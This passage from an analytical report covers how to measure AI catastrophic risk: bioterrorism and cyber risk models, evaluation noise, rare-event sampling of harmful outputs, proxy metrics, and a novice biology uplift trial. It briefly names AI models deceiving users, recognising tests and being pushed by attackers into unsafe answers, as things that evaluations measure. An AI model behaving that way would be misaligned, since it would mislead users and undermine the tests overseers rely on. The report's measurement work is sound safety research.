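Researchers have begun to build similar models of how people might misuse AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published by the research organisation SaferAI in December 2025, presents a set of models of cyber attacks. It divides each attack into steps and compares the expected harm with and without AI. The steps form a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events linked to it. Unlike a chain of independent steps, such a network can include causes that affect several steps, provided the analyst knows to add them.

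The measured inputs are AI systems' scores on two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. Human experts and language models then use those scores to estimate quantities such as the number of attacks and their chance of success. These estimates are judgements, so a precise test score doesn't make the calculated harm precise.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) acknowledges that its results assume the tests are accurate, and leaves a fuller analysis of common causes to later work. An error in a shared input can compound across steps. If one misleading test score led estimators to overestimate each of five successive steps by 10%, the calculated risk would be 61% too high. SaferAI hopes to check its models by publishing predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers, and by comparing them with data on real threats.

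Luca Righetti of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, built a simpler model of bioterrorism. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers only individuals and very small groups who might start an epidemic with an engineered virus. His model has six parameters:

| Parameter | Basis or value |
|---|---|
| Number of people with a given education | about 150,000 with a doctorate in laboratory biology and 20 million with a science or engineering degree |
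| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 1% of science and engineering graduates now, 11% in the main AI scenario |
| Share whom the authorities or other obstacles would stop | a third to two thirds |
| Share who would try in a given year | between 0.01 and 0.3 per million now |
| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | about 20%, with a range from 10% to 40% |
| Deaths if it does | about 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million |

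Researchers can count graduates and use a laboratory trial to measure how many of them succeed with an AI system's help. The 11% is a hypothetical threshold, chosen to show what such a result would mean. Righetti based the other parameters on past attacks, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

In the model, the annual chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% now (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and about 1% in the AI scenario (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year now to 14,000 in the AI scenario (1,200 to 305,000). Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave median chances of 0.1% now and 0.6% with AI. Their sixfold increase is close to Righetti's sevenfold one, though they may have agreed partly because they were reviewing his estimates.

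The model can show whether AI raises the risk even though the ranges with and without AI overlap. The chance that an attack starts an epidemic is the same in both cases, so uncertainty about it widens both ranges but cancels out of the ratio of the two risks.

One guess that doesn't cancel out is Righetti's assumption that AI would double the chance that people without a biology doctorate attempt an attack, in addition to making them more likely to succeed. Without the doubling, his central estimates give a risk more than 40% lower in the AI scenario. A laboratory trial can't test the doubling, because the participants are not terrorists deciding whether to attack.

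The model also leaves out attacks by states and larger groups, as well as accidents. The 0.3% survey estimate behind the running example covers large human-caused epidemics of every kind and is twice Righetti's present figure. The two estimates come from different methods and are not strictly comparable, but if both were right, a safeguard that cut the risk from lone attackers by a tenth would cut the total risk by about a twentieth.

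### Records of AI incidents

Records of real incidents could improve such models, most usefully by revealing paths to disaster that nobody had thought to include. They could also help estimate individual steps, such as how often a human reviewer stops an AI agent that has exceeded its permissions. They are much less reliable for showing whether the total risk has changed.

Nuclear regulators have unusually good records. American law requires plants to report safety failures, inspectors work permanently at every site, and penalties for concealment are severe. As a result, compliance is almost complete, according to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004). Public databases of AI incidents, by contrast, depend largely on news coverage and volunteers. Companies know about many more incidents than reach the press, but have reasons to keep embarrassing ones private.

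Even the nuclear record is hard to compare across years. Analysts identified 63 precursors in 1987 and 32 in 1988, but almost all of the drop came from leaving out events with scores below one in a million in 1988. By the same standard, there were 33 in 1987. The NRC also changed its reporting rules, selection methods and reactor models over the years. Sattison concluded that nobody should use the programme's reports to judge overall trends in risk.

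For AI, a small improvement in reporting could easily hide a small improvement in safety. Suppose a safeguard cuts the true number of incidents from 1,000 a year to 900, while a new law raises the share that companies report from 50% to 60%. Reports would rise from 500 to 540, and the safeguard would appear to have made things worse. Growth in AI use causes a similar problem, because twice as many users may produce twice as many incidents even if the systems are no more dangerous.

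A developer can avoid some of this problem by checking a random sample of its own systems' activity every month against the same criteria, instead of waiting for reports. Where only reports are available, serious incidents are a better guide to trends because people are likely to report them under almost any rules. But they are rarer, and with 50 a year, detecting a 10% fall would take about 30 years of records before the safeguard and another 30 after.

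## Comparing AI evaluation metrics by noise and relevance

It may take decades for a useful number of serious AI incidents to occur, but a developer can test an AI model thousands of times in a day. Such a test, or evaluation, gives the model questions or tasks and produces a score, such as the share of scenarios in which the model misbehaves. The score's usefulness as an intermediate metric depends on its noise (how much it varies by chance) and its relevance (how closely its changes follow changes in catastrophic risk).

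### Error bars for a test score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions its designers could have written. The standard error of a score p on n independent questions is then √(p(1−p)/n). If a model misbehaves in 10% of 500 scenarios, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. Two models tested on separate sets of 500 scenarios would need to differ by about 3.7 points for statistical significance.

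Many tests contain groups of related questions. A reading test may ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get most of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for these groups. For Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so the test was as informative as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. A safety test that consists of a few scenarios reworded many times has the same weakness.

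Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. If it answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is

(D + A/K) / n

where D is the variance of its chance of success from question to question, and A is the average variance of a single answer to a given question. Extra answers reduce only the second part. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success ranges evenly from 0 to 1, which makes D 1/12 and A 1/6. A second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, but even unlimited answers cut it by only two thirds.

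The gain from repeated runs can be much smaller. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model succeeded on all five runs or failed on all five for 80% of the problems. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model, though they would help more at settings that make answers more random. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

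### Testing two models on the same questions

A funder who wants to know whether a safeguard works needs the difference between two versions of a model. Giving both versions the same questions removes much of the noise, because a hard question tends to be hard for both. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed, which for the usual 5% threshold and 80% power is

n ≈ 7.85 × (D + A₁/K + A₂/K) / d²

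Here D is the variance across questions of the difference between the two versions' chances of success. A₁ and A₂ are the variances of a single answer from each version, and d is the difference to detect.

In the evenly spread example, if the two versions' chances of success have a correlation of 0.5, D is 1/12. Detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 3,600 questions with one answer from each version, 1,000 with ten answers and 730 with unlimited answers. (Miller gives 969 for the last case, because of an arithmetic slip that makes D 1/9.)

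*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that random variation in answers is usually the larger source of noise in paired comparisons. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 problems. If two models each solve about half of them, their separate scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing the results by problem and averaging many answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging repeated answers helps more here than it did for Zhou and colleagues' single scores, because pairing has already removed much of the variation in difficulty that repetition can't reduce.

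Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks, cost more to repeat. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine complete runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These estimates account only for variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks.

Some noise comes from variation in the intervention itself. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) studied revisions that language models made to the software connecting them to a set of puzzle games. With 27 independent series of revisions, the smallest average change the experiment could detect was about 6.4 points. Running every version an unlimited number of times might lower this only to about 5.9 points, because the revisions differed in how much they helped.

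### Signal and noise in benchmarks

Developers often train small models on several datasets, then train a large model on the dataset that produced the best small one. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) examines which benchmarks, or standard tests, make this choice reliable. It defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and its noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over the last few versions saved during training. Both are divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise therefore describes how well a benchmark separates a group of models, rather than how large one intervention's effect is compared with its standard error.

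Neither signal nor noise alone predicted how often small models ranked two datasets in the same order as large models did. The ratio of the two accounted for 63% of the variation between benchmarks. Heineman and colleagues then tried three ways of raising it:

- Keeping only the 16 sections of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the highest ratios made the small models' rankings 2.6 points more accurate than using the whole test. Sections with many wrong answer keys tended to have low ratios.
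- Averaging scores over several saved versions of each model raised the share of correct rankings from 68.9% to 71.3% on an average of 30 benchmarks.
- Replacing pass-or-fail marks with the probability a model gives to the right answer helped most. On MBPP, a programming test, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8 and the share of correct rankings from 68% to 95%.

A high signal-to-noise ratio doesn't make a benchmark relevant to safety, because any consistent difference between models counts as signal. For example, a spelling test could have a high ratio and no connection with catastrophic risk.

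### Making rare behaviour common

The most dangerous behaviours may be too rare to appear in an ordinary test. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

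Showing that a safeguard has lowered a rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 takes about 470,000 runs with the safeguard and 470,000 without it. Showing a 10% reduction from the same starting rate takes about 15 million runs each with and without the safeguard.

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed to measure a rare behaviour. Researchers first alter the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, for example by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with such answers. They then collect answers from the altered model and mark the harmful ones. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they can calculate how likely each answer was under both models. A harmful answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, and a harmless answer gets zero. The average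 weight estimates how often the original model gives harmful answers.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the altered model makes every harmful answer exactly 1,000 times as likely, so it gives one once in ten times. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.001. Among 1,000 answers from the altered model, about 100 are harmful, so the estimate of the original model's rate is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 9.5% of that rate. Direct sampling would need 1.1 million answers to be as precise. If the method worked this well both with and without the safeguard, about 350 answers in each case would be enough to detect the fall to 1 in 20,000.

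Real alterations make some harmful answers much more common than others. Suppose half of the original model's harmful answers are blunt and half are subtle, and the altered model gives blunt ones 10% of the time but subtle ones only once in a million. Nearly every batch of 1,000 answers from the altered model will contain no subtle ones, and the estimate will be about 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. About one batch in 1,000 will contain a subtle answer with a weight of 50, which raises the estimate to 5%. The method is right on average, but a developer who runs it once will probably get half the true rate. A safeguard that makes half of the harmful answers subtler without reducing their number could therefore appear to halve the rate.

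With 1,000 answers per request, Angell and colleagues mostly matched their estimates from 10,000 direct samples, and they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison is a rough check for the rarest behaviours, because 10,000 samples contain only one harmful answer on average when the rate is 1 in 10,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested their method on events whose probabilities they could estimate accurately in another way, mostly the appearance of a particular word in a short text. They trained the altered model to make the event more likely while penalising departures from the original. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, about 1,100 samples were enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million.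 Even including training, the method used more than 900 times less computation than direct sampling. But for a three-word sequence that occurs about once in 10,000 texts, including training meant the method used more than twice as much computation as direct sampling.

An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten can't show that a rate has halved. More samples would reduce the error, but Yang and colleagues found that the advantage over direct sampling shrinks as the required accuracy rises.

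Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, left the model unchanged and searched through its possible outputs. They repeatedly regenerated the later part of a children's story from a random point, and were more likely to keep the new version if it was harder to read. They did this with weaker and stronger preferences for difficult text, then corrected for them. This gave probability estimates for stories too rare to appear among 4 million direct samples. Doubling the length of the search changed some estimates for the rarest stories by nearly 100%, so Dorman and colleagues trust only their order of magnitude.

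### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Subset simulation breaks one very unlikely failure into a series of moderately unlikely steps. Analysts need a score for how close each case comes to failure. They draw a batch of cases, keep the highest-scoring 10%, and make small changes to these to produce a new batch, discarding any new case that scores below the cut-off for that 10%. They repeat this with each new batch. If a failure lies just beyond the fourth cut-off, its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

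Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, estimate that finding a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about 100,000 samples with a method that ranks cases by a score, compared with 10 million for direct sampling with a 10% error. The method's accuracy depends on the score. In a test on a program that reads handwritten digits, a standard version of the method estimated a failure rate of 0.96%, when the true rate was 0.40%. With a score based on a neural network's internal representation of each image, the average estimate was within about 1% of the true rate.

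Wang and colleagues also estimated how often attackers could get a language model to give unsafe answers. Their estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%, so the true accuracy is unknown. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, so successes weren't rare in the data. The overall rates were low because the researchers assumed that as few as one user in 1,000 was an attacker. When they applied the method to another type of attack without recalibrating it, the error rose to about 42%. A new safeguard may also change which attacks succeed, so a fair comparison may require recalibrating the method after the safeguard is in place.

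Other researchers are adapting staged methods to language models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) moves samples towards half-written answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches a model's internal activity.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Real users will send many requests that developers never tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures how likely each test request is to produce a harmful behaviour, and extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities to larger numbers of requests. This relies on a pattern that often holds for extreme values, in which each tenfold increase in requests brings the logarithm of the highest probability closer to zero by about the same proportion.

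For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁴, and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻³. The tenfold increase in requests shrank the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. At the same rate, two more tenfold increases would shrink it to 2.25 and then 1.69, so the worst of 100,000 requests should produce the behaviour about 2% of the time.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test requests to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, and a few unusual requests among the top ten in the test can change the forecast considerably.

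Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword harmful requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the probability rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Even a very precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave with real users.

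### How much a metric reveals about the risk

Suppose a developer could run a test so many times that its score had no sampling error at all. The score might still improve for reasons unrelated to the risk, for example because the model had become better at recognising tests. To see how much this matters, consider many interventions of the same general kind. Each changes the natural logarithm of the risk by some true amount, and V is the variance of these amounts. The metric, also on a logarithmic scale, changes by

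λ × true effect + unrelated movement + sampling error

The slope λ is how strongly the metric responds to a true change in the log-risk. The unrelated movement has variance ω² across interventions, and the sampling error has variance σ²/n after n runs. If the three parts are independent, the share of information about the true effect is

λ²V / (λ²V + ω² + σ²/n)

One way to compare metrics is by the squared correlation between the change in each metric and the true effect on risk. It equals 1 if the change in the metric predicts the effect exactly and 0 if it gives no information about it. With unlimited data, it is the same as the trial-level association that medical researchers use to judge surrogate endpoints.

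Suppose λ is 1, and the standard deviations of the true effects, unrelated movement and sampling error are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. The first figure means that a typical intervention raises or lowers the risk by about a tenth. A developer would get a sampling error of about 0.3 from 200 independent runs of each version of a model that misbehaves 10% of the time. The share of information is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09), or about 5%. Four times as many runs would raise it to 8%, and unlimited runs would raise it to only 10%, because the unrelated movement would remain.

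A share of 5% leaves a funder almost as uncertain as before. If measured misbehaviour falls by a quarter, and interventions of this kind are as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, the best estimate is that the risk has fallen by about 1.5%, with a 56% chance that it has fallen at all. With unlimited runs, these figures would be 3% and 62%. Unlimited runs would provide half of the information only if the standard deviation of the unrelated movement fell from 0.3 to 0.1.

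### Proxy metrics in online experiments

Online platforms face a milder version of this problem when they use short experiments to predict long-run effects. In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni and colleagues (2023) judge a short-term metric by the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the long-term outcome. The share of information is the square of that correlation. They combine metrics much as an investor combines stocks, and find that the best combination depends on the size of the new experiment.

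The better of two metrics can depend on the amount of data. Suppose both metrics have λ equal to 1 and the true effects again have a standard deviation of 0.1. Metric A has an unrelated movement of 0.3 and a sampling error of 0.1, while metric B has an unrelated movement of 0.1 and a sampling error of 0.5. A provides 9% of the information and B provides 4%, but with 25 times as much data, A provides 10% and B provides 33%. A funder should therefore choose A with a small budget and B with a large one.

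Combining metrics can also reduce unrelated movement. Averaging nine metrics whose unrelated movements are independent and 0.3 each would reduce the unrelated movement to 0.1 and, with unlimited data, raise the share of information from 10% to 50%. But if all nine improve whenever the model gets better at recognising tests, averaging them won't remove that shared error.

A later paper, *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut et al., 2024), combines many past experiments to correct for the false relationships that noise can create between short-term and long-term effects, and describes how Netflix applies the method. For a global catastrophe, there are no past outcomes to learn from, so an analyst has to assume λ, ω and V.

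### Comparing four kinds of AI metric

The formula is still useful for comparing metrics if the analyst keeps guesses separate from measurements. In the comparison below, the true effects of a developer's safeguards have an assumed standard deviation of 0.1. All the assumed values are only illustrative.

**Capability tests** measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through laboratory work. Most safeguards hardly change what a model can do, so the slope is low. It would be much higher for an intervention that removed dangerous knowledge.

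**Tendency tests** measure how often a model chooses to misbehave, for example by deceiving its user. These have the values from the 5% example.

**Safeguard stress tests** measure how often people or programs get past a model's protections. If half of the total risk depends on those protections, a safeguard that cuts successful attacks by a fifth cuts the total risk by a tenth, so the metric moves about twice as much as the risk (a slope of about 2). Some of the metric's movement is unrelated to risk, mainly because real attackers may use different methods from the testers.

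**Adoption of safety practices** is the share of leading developers that follow a practice, such as monitoring their AI agents. An analyst can count every leading developer, so the metric has no sampling error. But developers may adopt the practice on paper without changing much, so a large part of the metric's movement is unrelated to risk.

| Metric | Slope λ (assumed) | Unrelated movement ω (assumed) | Sampling error (calculated from the size of the test) | Share of information | Share with unlimited data |
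|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 3% | 4% |
| Tendency tests | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5% | 10% |
| Safeguard stress tests | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 29% | 31% |
| Adoption of practices | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 4% | 4% |

The sampling errors are based on testing each version of the model with 800 questions for a capability test with a 50% score, 200 runs for a tendency test, and 1,800 attempts for a stress test with a 10% attack success rate. More data would noticeably help only the tendency tests.

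Stress tests do best here, but this depends on the assumed values. If real attackers differ so much from the testers that the unrelated movement is 0.6, the share for stress tests falls from 29% to 10%. If more realistic scenarios reduced the unrelated movement of tendency tests to 0.1, those tests could provide up to 50% of the information.

Developers can test some of these assumptions. They can estimate part of ω by making changes that shouldn't affect the risk, such as rephrasing the test scenarios, and recording how much the score moves. This estimate is probably too low, because a real safeguard may also change the score in ways that rephrasing doesn't. They can check that the slope isn't zero by training a model to misbehave and seeing whether its score gets worse. But they can't measure the size of the slope without knowing how much the training changed the risk of a catastrophe.

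## A worked case: a laboratory trial and forecasts of an epidemic

An analyst who compares AI metrics has to assume how closely each one tracks the risk of a catastrophe. For epidemics that AI might help someone start, researchers have measured some of the links that the analyst would otherwise have to guess. They have tested how well AI models answer biology questions, how much the models help novices answer them, and how much they help novices with laboratory work. Forecasters have then estimated how much success in the laboratory would change the risk of an epidemic. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the increase in a person's success at a task from having access to an AI model.

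### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology, ran the laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Participants worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

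Participants attempted five tasks with low-risk materials. Three of these formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

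### Why 153 people were too few

Hong and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. They chose a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, with a 5% chance of a false positive. On those assumptions, about 75 people per group would give 90% power.

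They calculated these figures from assumed success rates for the three tasks and an assumed correlation of 0.4 between success at growing cells and success at producing the virus, so errors in the task rates carried through to the figures for the whole sequence. The plan assumed that 53% of the internet group would succeed at growing cells, and 55% did. But it also assumed that 58.5% would succeed at assembling DNA and 42% at producing the virus, and the actual rates were 18% and 12%.

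If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the others, only about one person in the internet group would have completed all three at these rates. Five did, because people who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at the others. Multiplying the three measured rates would have given about a fifth of the observed rate of completing the sequence.

With so few successes, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

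### What the intermediate steps added

The separate tasks gave more information, because people completed most of them more often than the whole sequence.

| Task | Internet alone | With AI models | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
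| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

If AI models really raise success at growing cells from 55% to 69%, a study with about 200 people per group would usually detect it. Detecting the same relative gain in the core sequence would take about 4,100 per group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can swing a result when only about 6% succeed. It also acknowledges that a single task is a less direct measure of whether someone could make a virus.

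The gain in growing cells just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was larger and significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, at 80% compared with 62.5% (p = 0.025), but that comparison is less trustworthy because access to AI may have affected who kept coming. Growing cells was also one of four secondary outcomes, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons.

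They also divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. The steps are far from independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four. A few capable people can therefore put their group ahead at many steps at once. If the steps were independent and AI made no difference, the chance of the AI group being ahead at 21 or more would be about 1 in 180,000. A fairer analysis counts only the furthest step each person reached in each task. It gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI models helped people get further.

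### Pooling the five tasks

After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. In outline, the log-odds that person i succeeds at task j are

aⱼ + sᵢ + bⱼ × AIᵢ

where aⱼ is how easy the task is, sᵢ is the person's skill, bⱼ is the effect of AI on that task, and AIᵢ is 1 for people with AI models and 0 for the others. The model treats the five effects as draws from one bell curve and estimates the centre and width of the curve from the data. The estimate for each task then moves towards the average of all five, and it moves furthest where successes are few.

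The pooled estimate for the core sequence was a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical new task of the same kind it was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. On a logarithmic scale, the pooled interval for the core sequence is about half as wide as the original, a reduction that would have taken about four times as many participants without pooling.

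Some of this precision comes from the extra data, and some from the assumption that AI has similar effects on different tasks. Participants' conversations with the AI models give a reason to doubt that assumption. People growing cells got useful step-by-step instructions, but people assembling DNA often got the wrong sequences and materials. If AI helps with one task and hinders another, the average effect doesn't describe either task. Five tasks are also too few to show how much the effects vary, so the result depends partly on what the analysts assumed about that variation beforehand. Hong and colleagues tried four versions of the statistical model and got broadly similar averages, but their estimates for individual tasks differed.

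### Online questions and laboratory work

Tests of AI models alone had suggested a much larger effect. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) examined whether novices could use such knowledge. In the study, 57 people answered questions and did programming tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest task. Some worked with AI models and others with only the internet.

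The models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Adjusted accuracy rose roughly 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. One benchmark showed no significant difference, perhaps because everyone received the most important scientific paper at the start.

Ten people produced nearly all the answers on six of the eight benchmarks, about 390 in total. They alternated between working with and without AI, so Zhang and colleagues could compare each person's results under both conditions, which removes much of the noise. But 390 answers from ten people provide much less evidence about novices in general than answers from 390 people would.

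Accuracy rose 3.4-fold online, while the risk ratio in the laboratory was 0.79. The two results differ by only a little over two standard errors because the laboratory estimate is so uncertain, but some of the gap is probably real. Both studies used models of the same generation, so differences between the models are unlikely to explain it. Laboratory work requires skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

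A developer who used the online score as a surrogate for laboratory success would have predicted a large gain in mid-2025, but the trial found no sign of one in the core sequence. One pair of studies can't show that the surrogate is useless, since the usual tests of a surrogate compare effects across many trials. Online and laboratory uplift might still rise together as models improve, with laboratory uplift lagging. But a safeguard that removed all the help with online questions might have made no difference in the laboratory in 2025, because there may have been little laboratory uplift to begin with.

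The laboratory trial is itself a surrogate for what a terrorist could do. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. They had eight weeks to complete the tasks and received four hours of training in using AI. Someone with more time might get more out of the models, but would also face obstacles that the trial left out. A safeguard's effect on success in the trial could therefore be larger or smaller than its effect on real attempts.

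### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known outside the trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

Superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% success without AI and 16% with it. Virologists were furthest away, with 30% and 40%, mainly because they overestimated how well novices would do without AI. Their medians imply that AI would multiply success by 1.3, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. A funder who wants to know the effect of AI might therefore prefer the virologists' forecasts, even though their predicted success rates were less accurate. The groups were small, and the differences between them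 were not statistically significant.

The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, the same as in the institute's earlier biorisk survey. A quarter of the forecasters answered 0.005% or less, and another quarter answered 1% or more.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median of the 65 estimates fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If each forecaster who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 9 would happen only about 0.6% of the time, so noise is an unlikely explanation. But the forecasters had also seen one another's answers and three months of other news. No comparison group answered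 again without learning the results, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the trial.

The fall of 0.1 percentage points is more than three times the effect of the intervention in the running example, although the trial did not make an epidemic less likely.

### An exchange rate between uplift and risk

The institute also asked what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial with 2026 models gave various results. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. The first two answers imply an exchange rate between success in the laboratory and the risk of an epidemic:

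ln(0.7/0.3) / ln(25/5) ≈ 0.53

This is the slope of the line between the two answers when success and risk are both plotted on logarithmic scales. If the slope also applies to small changes, a 10% relative fall in success goes with a relative fall in risk of about 5%. However, the slope rises to about 0.9 between 25% and 50% success, so the forecasters considered further gains more dangerous.

A simpler account fits the answers almost as well. Suppose a third of the 0.3% risk is proportional to novices' success with AI, and the rest comes from governments, accidents and people who are already skilled. A fivefold rise in success would then raise the risk to 0.7%, and a tenfold rise would raise it to 1.2%, close to the forecasters' 1.3%. For small changes this account gives a lower exchange rate, because a 10% fall in success would cut the risk by only 3.3%. We can't tell from the survey which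 account is right for small changes, because the institute asked only about large ones.

Both exchange rates are beliefs about the risk, because nobody has observed how the number of epidemics changes when novices become better at laboratory work. Other assumptions give other rates. In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, for example, the risk rises sevenfold when the share of science graduates who could make a virus rises elevenfold, which implies a slope of about 0.8.

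The forecasters' rate may also overstate what a safeguard could achieve. If a new trial found 25% success, the forecasters would learn that AI had become more capable in general, and might also expect it to help trained scientists. A safeguard that stopped novices from getting help would not undo those other changes. The institute reports that forecasters linked the trial's results more closely to the ability to make a virus than to the risk of an outbreak, which also depends on whether anyone tries and whether the virus spreads.

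### How many novices it would take

A small trial can detect a large uplift. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial with 80% power needs about 46 people per group to distinguish a success rate of 5% from one of 25%, but about 28,000 per group to distinguish 5% from 4.5%. At a slope of 0.53, cutting the success rate from 5% to 4.5% would lower the risk only from 0.3% to about 0.284%. To lower the risk to 0.27%, as in the running example, a safeguard would have to cut the success rate from 5% to about 4.1%.

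| Success rates to distinguish | People per group for 80% power | People per group for 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 25% | 46 | 76 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 715 |
| 5% and 7% | 2,200 | 3,700 |
| 5% and 4.1% | 8,000 | 14,000 |
| 5% and 4.5% | 28,000 | 47,000 |

A trial with 8,000 people per group would be enormous but possible, whereas collecting half a million years of history is not. The trial would still measure only the effect on novices' success. If only a third of the risk depends on that success, a fall to 4.1% would cut the risk by about 6% instead of 10%. A larger trial would not show which figure was right.

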